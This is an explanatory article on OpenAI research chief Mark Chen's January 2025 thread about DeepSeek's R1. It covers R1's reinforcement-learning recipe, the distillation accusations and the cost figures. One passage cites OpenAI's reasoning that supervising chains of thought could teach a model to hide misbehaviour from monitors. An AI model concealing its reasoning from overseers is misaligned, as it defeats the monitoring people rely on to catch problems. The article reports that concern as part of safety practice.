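# Mark Chen's statement that DeepSeek "independently found some of the core ideas" behind OpenAI's o1

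## What did Mark Chen write about DeepSeek, and when?

On January 28, 2025, Mark Chen, who led research at the American AI company OpenAI, posted a thread on the social network X about a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek. Eight days earlier, DeepSeek had released a model named R1 and a paper on how it trained R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Chen congratulated the company and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. He also wrote that he thought the outside reaction was "somewhat overblown, especially in narratives around cost".

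The whole thread is under 200 words long, and Chen wrote it for people who already know how companies build such models.

### The models and the terms

Companies train large language models in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and many facts, but it mostly just continues whatever text it gets. Further training turns it into something people can use. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from December 2024.

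Models do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Older models would produce one on request, but o1 and R1 are reasoning models, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train them mainly through reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem whose answer they can check, such as a competition maths question, and let it try many times. They reward the attempts that end in the right answer, adjust the model to make similar reasoning more likely, and repeat this over thousands of problems. Before 2023 this mostly failed, because models made mistakes partway through the chain so often that there were hardly any correct attempts to reward.

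OpenAI previewed o1 on September 12, 2024, and released the full version on December 5. According to a profile of Chen on the blog digidai, the reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning but said little about how, and it hid o1's raw chain of thought from users.

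DeepSeek is a small company in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, pays for it. It released R1 on January 20, 2025, for anyone to download. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explained that month that the licence also allows people to train new models on R1's outputs. *On DeepSeek's r1*, an early review, judged the quality of R1's answers "still a notch below o1" but found the model dramatically cheaper.

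The last term, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another. It has two uses, and it is easy to misread Chen without knowing both. A company can distil its own large model into a small one that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek did this with R1, and two of the resulting models beat OpenAI's smaller o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks. A company can also train a model on a competitor's outputs, and so copy abilities that the competitor paid to develop.

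### The thread in order

Chen began by congratulating DeepSeek on R1, which he called an "o1-level reasoning model". He then said, based on DeepSeek's research paper, that the company had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

However, Chen went on to write that the external response had been somewhat overblown, especially the stories about cost. He argued that because the field now has two paradigms, pre-training and reasoning, developers can work toward a given level of ability on two axes instead of one, "which leads to lower costs".

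Chen gave no formula, but his reasoning can be written as one. Let *p* be the effort that goes into pre-training and *r* the effort that goes into reasoning, and suppose a model's ability is some function *f*(*p*, *r*). Previously, *r* was close to zero, and developers could reach a target ability only by raising *p*. A developer who can vary both will look for the cheapest pair that reaches the target. That pair can't cost more than the old solution, which is still available, and it will often cost a good deal less. On this view, one should roughly expect a cheap and capable reasoning model once developers can vary *r* as well as *p*, and OpenAI could vary both too.

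A company can also spend more on both axes instead of holding ability fixed and saving money, and Chen wrote that OpenAI would do this "aggressively". Colleagues made much the same point that week. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, called algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling complementary. Breakthroughs improve the results from a given amount of computing, while scaling increases that amount.

Chen wrote that as research in distillation matures, work on cost and work on capability are "increasingly decoupled". A company's ability to serve a model cheaply, "especially at higher latency", does not show that it can build a better one. Latency is the wait for an answer. A provider that lets its users wait longer can process more requests together on the same chips, which lowers the cost of each answer. Distillation also lowers the cost, by moving much of a large model's ability into a small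 one, but neither method extends the limit of what the best models can do.

This part of the thread is about serving cost, the cost of running a finished model for its users, while much of the excitement that week was about training cost. In the Fortune article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, McKenna (2025) repeated the circulating figure of under $6 million for R1, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. McKenna also quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who thought that figure wildly misleading as the cost of R1 but took the saving in serving cost seriously, and said R1 was 93% cheaper to use than o1. Chen's phrase "narratives around cost" could refer to both kinds of cost, and Chen never separates them in the thread.

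Chen closed with OpenAI's plans. The company would keep lowering its serving costs, remained optimistic about its research, and would ship better models "this quarter and over the year". The first of them, the small reasoning model o3-mini, came out three days later. (OpenAI had already announced the o3 family in December, so this was not much of a gamble.)

### The date, and what came before and after

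Chen published the first post in his thread at about 18:10 UTC on Tuesday, January 28, shortly after 10 a.m. in San Francisco, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID on X. TheZvi's newsletter roundup *DeepSeek*, whose full title dates it to that Wednesday, already included the thread.

By then, US technology shares had fallen steeply on Monday, January 27. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, had used the word "overblown" by that evening, according to McKenna. GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025) counted Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein among several stock analysts who said the same of Wall Street's reaction. Chen was expressing a view that others had already put forward, though he knew much more about how o1 works.

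OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to R1 before Chen did. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) dates his post to Monday, while the copy embedded in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* is dated January 28, a Tuesday. Both dates can be right, since a Monday evening in California is already Tuesday in Europe. Altman called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and said it was "legit invigorating" to have a new competitor. He promised that OpenAI would bring some releases forward and "obviously deliver much better models", and said computing power mattered more than ever.

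Altman and Chen agree on most of this, especially the need for more computing. Altman singled out the price for praise and wrote nothing about where DeepSeek's methods came from. Chen played down the price and praised the research, and only he wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

Altman's tone was cooler later that week. The Hill reported that at an event in Washington, he put R1 at a level of capability that OpenAI had reached "quite some time ago".

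The accusation that DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI became public at almost the same time as Chen's thread. Baker had already suggested on Monday that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to GPT-4o or o1. News broke on Tuesday that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data without permission, according to Reuters' *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said on Wednesday, January 29, that the company was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

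Chen's congratulation came about a day before OpenAI's first public allegation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed the suspicious activity in the fall of 2024 and that Microsoft had notified OpenAI. At least some people at OpenAI were probably already suspicious when Chen wrote "independently", though it is unclear whether he was one of them. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI learned something overnight and changed its mind.

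### Chen's title

TheZvi's roundup gives Chen's title as Chief Research Officer. According to digidai, Chen became senior vice president of research in September 2024, after Chief Research Officer Bob McGrew left, and took over McGrew's title only in March 2025. If that is right, the roundup's title for Chen is two months early.

But a January newsletter can't have taken Chen's title from a March announcement. People were probably already using the title for him, and OpenAI made it formal or widened the job's scope in the spring. "Research chief" is safe to use for either date, and it is the phrase used in *Singapore miles ahead in depth of technical knowledge*, an interview on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board.

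From September 2024 Chen ran OpenAI's research organisation with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and digidai quotes a description of the two as "key architects" of o1 and its successor o3. Chen could therefore compare DeepSeek's paper with a method that OpenAI had never published, which is a reason to take the first half of his thread seriously. His position is also a reason for some caution about the second half, because OpenAI was about to spend enormous sums on computing and he had a strong interest in readers not concluding that $6 million would be enough.

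### What Chen did not claim

Chen gave no dollar figure and, unlike some others that week, did not call DeepSeek's reported training cost false. Chen's word "overblown" described the response to R1, and a person could agree with it while accepting every number that DeepSeek published.

Chen also gave DeepSeek only limited credit. He wrote "some of the core ideas", but didn't list them or say how many DeepSeek hadn't found. He was referring to ideas that OpenAI found "on our way to o1", which may not all have been used in the finished model. The term "o1-level" describes a model's performance, and two models can perform equally well after quite different training.

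Chen did not mention copying, so he neither alleged it nor ruled it out. In his thread, "distillation" refers to a way to make models cheaper to serve, though a reader who had seen Wednesday's headlines could easily take it for a hint of copying. The word "independently" is in tension with the allegation that followed, but Chen applied it to the ideas in DeepSeek's paper. A company could work out a training method independently and still have a competitor's outputs in its training data.

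One-line summaries of the thread drop most of these limits. For example, *OpenAI Research Chief on AI Advances*, a page by lzwjava labeled "Generated by AI", summarizes Chen's career and says he praised DeepSeek "for independently discovering o1-level reasoning concepts" in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January. Chen didn't make the statement there, but the mistake is understandable because he did take part in such a session on January 31. The wording is a worse problem. Chen applied "o1-level" to the model and "independently" to some of the ideas, but the summary combines them into a claim that DeepSeek had independently found concepts equal to o1's. It also omits "some" and the complaint about cost.

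## Did DeepSeek find o1's methods on its own?

Chen's word "independently" could mean that DeepSeek worked without knowing o1's unpublished details, without knowing that the general approach worked, or without training on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek very probably worked out its recipe without OpenAI's details. But it knew the approach worked, because OpenAI had announced this four months before R1 came out. DeepSeek admits that some of OpenAI's outputs probably reached R1's base model through ordinary web pages, but the public evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning.

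### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), was the main public source on o1's training. OpenAI wrote that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the process needed little data. Two graphs showed o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for high school students, rising steadily both as OpenAI used more computing power in training and as it let the model think for longer. The post also listed habits o1 had learned in training, such as correcting its own mistakes and trying a different approach when stuck, and included a few of o1-preview's raw chains of thought.

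So a competitor knew what to aim for and that more computing would help. But OpenAI left out most of what anyone would need to repeat the work, including the algorithm, the exact rewards and the training problems. An outsider couldn't tell whether people had first written example chains of thought for o1 to imitate, or how much o1 relied on elaborate search. o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt per problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

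### R1-Zero

DeepSeek filled these gaps with a surprisingly simple method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues posted in January and later expanded, describes a first model called R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. They used a short template to prompt the model for a reasoning process followed by an answer. For maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For programming problems, it ran the code against tests. The model also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers. No part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

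The researchers turned these rewards into training with GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO scores each answer against the rest of the group. If answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its score, called the advantage, is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. Without the format reward, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model keep the process stable.

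If only one of the 16 answers were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more. If all 16 were wrong, none would stand out and the model would learn nothing from that question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper for *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The method therefore needs a base model that is already decent at guessing, as V3-Base was.

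DeepSeek invented GRPO, but it may not be one of the "core ideas" Chen meant. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO avoids this by using the average reward for a group of answers instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO seems to make the training easier and reduce the compute it needs, but it doesn't seem to be essential.

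*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in Nature, reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (The January paper gave a final score of 71.0%.) The model's answers also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" barely appeared early on, then became common after about 8,000 training steps.

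Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that V3-Base already produced some self-correcting passages before any reinforcement learning. The training probably amplified a habit that the base model had picked up from its data.

DeepSeek's failures also suggest that it had to find out for itself which published ideas would work. The researchers tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, an approach on which OpenAI had published research in 2023, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, but found that text has far too many possible continuations to search this way. A team with inside knowledge of o1 would have had less reason to spend time on these methods, unless o1 used them itself. This evidence is modest, since DeepSeek is describing its own history.

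### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It published scores for the intermediate models, Dev1 to Dev3.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning directly on the base model | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Trained the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% |
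| Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Retrained the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% |

The chains for Dev1 came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the ones with correct answers, then used human annotators and its own model V3 to make them more readable. For Dev3, DeepSeek selected about 600,000 reasoning examples in a similar way from the model's output after its first round of reinforcement learning. Another 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions, and DeepSeek reused part of V3's training data for them.

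All this work added less than two percentage points to R1-Zero's AIME score. It helped much more in other areas, such as programming, where R1 had a Codeforces rating of 2,029 and R1-Zero had 1,444. But R1-Zero, the first and simplest experiment, already had most of the mathematical ability. If DeepSeek found one of o1's core ideas, the best candidate is that a strong base model will develop long, self-correcting chains of thought when developers reward only the result.

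A later essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), supports this reading. It describes reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", and says OpenAI has tried to judge outcomes without supervising the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and feared that supervision would teach the model to hide them. DeepSeek took the same approach with R1-Zero, but because it wanted the model to explore freely and worried that a model trained to grade answers would be too easy to fool.

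R1 departs from OpenAI's rule. DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping its chain of thought in one language and trained it to think in a conversational, first-person style, mainly because users preferred that. The two companies may well have built rather different models around the same central idea.

### Was R1 "o1-level"?

In mathematics, R1 performed about as well as o1. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. But problems from that exam had been on the web for months, and DeepSeek concedes that its filters could miss a reworded copy. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after R1's release, so R1 can't have memorised the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives average scores of 11.3 out of 15 for R1 and 12.0 for o1. GPT-4o scored 2.0, DeepSeek's own V3 3.3, and the human participants an average of 6.2. The gap of 0.7 problems between R1 and o1 is small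 next to those differences.

R1 matched o1 less closely outside mathematics. It was slightly ahead on one set of programming problems (65.9% to 63.4%) but behind on another, which tests editing code in several languages (53.3% to 61.7%). On difficult science questions, it scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. The largest gap was in factual knowledge, where R1 correctly answered 30.1% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA and o1 answered 47.0%. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores on these tests from official reports instead of running the tests itself. Small differences are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

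One would expect roughly this pattern if DeepSeek had found a similar way to train reasoning and applied it to a different base model. But a good copy of o1 would also score about as well as o1.

### Did DeepSeek know that the approach worked?

In the introduction to their January paper, DeepSeek's researchers credit o1 as the first model to improve its answers by making the chain of thought longer, and they use it as the standard that other methods had failed to reach. They also report that reinforcement learning did little for the first small models they tried, so they moved to larger ones, including a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Alibaba released that series a week after OpenAI previewed o1, so at least some of DeepSeek's decisive work came after OpenAI's announcement.

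OpenAI was also much earlier than DeepSeek. Pachocki says the first results that made OpenAI confident about scaling up reasoning models came in mid-2023, about a year and a half before R1, from an internal project called RLSlow. OpenAI didn't publish those results, so DeepSeek couldn't copy from them.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. They used it to raise a small model's score on a standard set of maths problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. This shows that DeepSeek didn't get its algorithm from the o1 launch, but not that it already had R1-Zero's main idea. The small model had first learned from worked solutions, and its gain was much smaller than the one R1-Zero made later.

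Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a report on its model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning with long chains of thought, without tree search or step-by-step rewards, and reported results comparable to o1's. When two companies publish such similar methods at nearly the same time, they are probably drawing on the same public knowledge, to which the o1 launch was the most important recent addition.

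In June 2026, the OpenAI employee known as roon asked how much o1's launch post had revealed, and people replied that the pieces were already public. They have a point. By 2022, researchers had published both chain-of-thought prompting and STaR, a method that trains a model on those of its own chains of thought that lead to correct answers. But researchers had also published many other ideas, most of which didn't lead to anything like o1. The launch post showed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought kept improving performance as OpenAI scaled it up. Even without technical details, knowing this helps a company decide where to put its limited computing power.

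So DeepSeek's discovery was independent in the sense that it still had to find a method that worked, but it knew OpenAI had succeeded and could be fairly confident that such a method existed.

Others soon repeated the basic result. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, in a project called TinyZero, and saw it learn to check its own attempts. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology greatly improved a 7-billion-parameter model's performance in mathematics by training it on about 8,000 problems. These teams had DeepSeek's paper, so their success is little evidence of how DeepSeek found its methods. It does show that the published method works without undisclosed techniques, at least on a small scale.

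### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, writes that rumours of distillation had circulated since DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before R1. The day after Chen's thread, Nolan reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. OpenAI was saying at the time that it was reviewing signs of it. Sacks didn't describe the evidence, and OpenAI declined to give Nolan details, so the public has had to judge the accusation against R1 mostly on the accusers' word.

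The accusation has some basis. OpenAI can see how people use its models, and there were reports of suspicious activity in the fall of 2024, when DeepSeek was presumably working on V3 and R1. But it matters a great deal what DeepSeek could have taken, and OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought.

A model's reasoning ability is much easier to copy when its chain of thought is visible. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on examples generated with R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored only 47.0%. Anyone with a large supply of o1's raw reasoning could have trained a model on it, as DeepSeek did with the R1 examples.

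But OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, followed by the answer. In 2024 it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for this, and Pachocki now confirms that preventing distillation was a secondary aim, after monitoring. Nolan suggests that o1's step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival. They could have helped somewhat, for example by supplying correct solutions to hard problems or clear explanations, but they wouldn't have contained the long stretches of doubt and backtracking that distinguish R1's reasoning. The launch post did include some raw chains of thought, which could show DeepSeek what to look for but were far too few to train on.

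DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in documents that accompanied the peer-reviewed paper in Nature. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In an appendix to the updated *DeepSeek-R1*, they add that they pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. The researchers write that they did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the final phase of pre-training.

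That concession matters because R1-Zero depended on a base model that was already good at producing correct answers, and OpenAI's text may have made it better. Still, it's unlikely that much of this text was o1's reasoning. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as V3-Base's knowledge cutoff, two months before the o1 preview. If that is right, the answers on those pages came from older OpenAI models, which didn't produce long chains of thought like o1's.

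DeepSeek also ran a test that avoids the problem. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, too early for its training data to include o1's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's version. These scores are far below R1-Zero's, so the test can't rule out that a full-sized R1-Zero benefited from OpenAI's work. But it does show that the method improves reasoning without any examples from o1.

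DeepSeek's denial covers the reasoning examples and the pre-training data more fully than the roughly 200,000 other examples, some of which came from V3's earlier training. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's outputs on purpose, these other examples would be a natural place for them. The outputs could have improved R1's writing or general answers while contributing little to the mathematical ability that made it famous.

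The outside experts Scientific American quotes lean towards believing DeepSeek. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but thought other labs' replications made this unnecessary to explain R1's performance. That seems right, although nobody outside DeepSeek can check because it hasn't released its full training data.

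### What OpenAI and others have alleged since

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in a memo to the US House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026) describes the purpose as training the next generation of R1 and quotes OpenAI on "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences. Reuters, in The News, adds that OpenAI had linked the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. In *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also interprets the memo as an allegation about the past year.

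These accusations are more specific than those of January 2025, but they mostly concern what DeepSeek did after releasing R1. If they are true, it is more plausible that DeepSeek also used OpenAI's outputs earlier, but we still wouldn't know whether it did, or whether the outputs mattered to R1's reasoning.

Others in Washington have been less careful about the difference. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated outright that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack "in early 2025". That date fits poorly with R1's release on January 20. Mahmood also cited a DeepSeek paper that he said described using external data to improve R1. If this is the R1 paper, it doesn't support the charge, because using external data is not the same as deliberately collecting OpenAI's outputs, which DeepSeek denies doing.

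In a White House memo that month, Michael Kratsios accused actors in China and elsewhere of distillation on an industrial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Congress that they detected such activity from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. By then the dispute was about a whole industry's conduct, and R1 was mainly its best-known example.

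## What did the $5.6 million figure cover?

The $5.6 million figure was the cost of the computing time for the final training run of V3, the model whose base version DeepSeek later turned into R1. It came from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published about four weeks before R1. Chen did not mention a cost, but people often repeated this figure that week.

### The calculation

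Companies measure training in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip used for training, and one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 GPU made to comply with US export controls.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
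| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Almost all of the cost is pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each trillion took about 180,000 GPU-hours. On 2,048 chips, the full pre-training run comes to 54 days.

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek didn't rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses $1.50 to $3 for similar estimates, which would put V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Because the dollar figure depends on the assumed price, the GPU-hours are the better number to debate.

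The $5.6 million total covers only the "official training" of V3, according to DeepSeek's report. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see whether it matters. It also leaves out salaries, data collection and cleaning, the purchase of the cluster, and the cost of serving users. V3's post-training used outputs from an early model in the R1 series, and the $10,000 counted for that stage doesn't seem to include the cost of training that model.

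DeepSeek described the figure honestly but also promoted it. The V3 report says "our total training costs amount to only $5.576M" and lists the exclusions in the next sentence. Its abstract gives the GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning any exclusions.

### How V3's cost became R1's

The $5.6 million figure was public well before the panic. On December 26, 2024, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called it by far the most interesting detail of the V3 report and correctly identified it as the cost of V3.

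DeepSeek's January paper on R1 gave no training cost, and much of the press used V3's instead. SiliconANGLE's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese startup DeepSeek stuns AI world* (2025) said R1 was "trained for just $5.6 million". McKenna also used V3's cost for R1 and added that the work had taken two months, but that too was a figure for V3, whose pre-training took roughly that long.

The BBC's explainer *DeepSeek: The Chinese AI app that has the world talking* gave the cost as $6 million straight after describing R1, and compared it with the "over $100m" that Sam Altman alluded to for GPT-4. It's unclear whether Altman's number covers one training run or the whole project, so the two figures may not be comparable.

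### The $294,000 for R1's own training

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the material that accompanied its Nature paper. An appendix to the updated *DeepSeek-R1* gives the breakdown:

- Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours ($202,000).
- Creating the examples for R1's supervised stages took 5,000 GPU-hours ($10,000).
- Training R1 itself took the same 512 chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours ($82,000).

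R1's 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each come to $294,000. Adding the $5.576 million for V3, its base model, gives about $5.9 million. The January headlines gave V3's cost as R1's, but "under $6 million" is about right for R1's final-run cost if V3 is included.

The 198 hours also look believable. R1-Zero's training had about 650 rounds of 8,192 answers each, so a round lasted about 18 minutes on average. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that DeepSeek served R1 to users at around 50 tokens a second. At that speed, the longest allowed answer would take 11 minutes for most of the training and 22 minutes near the end, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. This check is rough, but a total much smaller or larger than 198 hours would have been suspicious.

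The $294,000 figure also excludes the cost of the base model and of preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. It has no entry for failed approaches, the small distilled models or the people who edited R1's training examples.

Some of the coverage made the reverse of January's mistake. A Reuters story, which CTV News ran as *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, compared the $294,000 with Altman's $100 million without mentioning V3's cost. It also said R1 had trained for a total of 80 hours, which accounts for only $82,000 of the $294,000. Scientific American explained that the $294,000 was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model, but its subheading still said DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000".

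### What the critics disputed

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the idea that DeepSeek developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". According to Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, he said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost". That is correct, but DeepSeek's report had said much the same in December, so he was correcting the press rather than the report. He also said that Google's Gemini models were more efficient than DeepSeek's, but gave no figures.

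Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the $6 million at face value but disputed what people compared it with. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million "what cost US AI companies billions". Anthropic had trained its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months before the essay, and Amodei thought it was still the better model.

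Amodei then argued that V3's low cost was roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet would be three or four times cheaper by the time of V3. He allowed another factor of two because he thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, so a saving of up to eightfold would be normal. V3 was therefore cheaper than the trend predicted only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, eight times V3's cost, and his figure of "a few $10M's" for Sonnet suggests that it probably didn't.

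This argument depends on two multipliers that Amodei estimated himself while running a competitor and lobbying for tighter chip controls. But Epoch AI, a research institute, reached a similar view, guessing that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US labs in software efficiency.

The largest estimates came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs alone, and believed it had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If those chips all performed as well as H800s, they could supply all of V3's GPU-hours in less than two and a half days.

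These are quite rough outside estimates. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a short summary of the same article, gives the server spending as about $1.3 billion, so SemiAnalysis seems to have revised its figure. DeepSeek also shares the hardware with High-Flyer, which uses it for trading. A company still owns its servers after a training run, so their purchase price should not be counted as the cost of V3. The rent for two months is not the cost of running DeepSeek, either.

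Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek left R1's computing needs out of the January paper because including them would reveal that it had more chips than it admitted. The September figures don't support this. If they are accurate, R1 needed only a quarter as many chips as V3.

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was similar, $5.9 million of final runs would imply between $26 million and $61 million of research computing. This estimate is crude because it rests on three companies and ignores the other models DeepSeek was releasing.

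DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (around $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025, including rented servers and new chips, according to figures from The Information cited by Huang (2026) in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (roughly, "DeepSeek, racing towards an IPO, isn't short of money"). That is about 30 times the cost of V3's final training run, but it covers the year after V3 and excludes the chips DeepSeek already had.

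Amodei claimed that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US labs. This is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. DeepSeek spent far more than the $5.6 million in the headlines, but probably still much less than OpenAI.

### Was the final run really that cheap?

Some people doubted the GPU-hours themselves, but outsiders can check whether they fit the model. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only a part of itself for each token. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and about 37 billion of them are active at a time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Epoch AI calculated:

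6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

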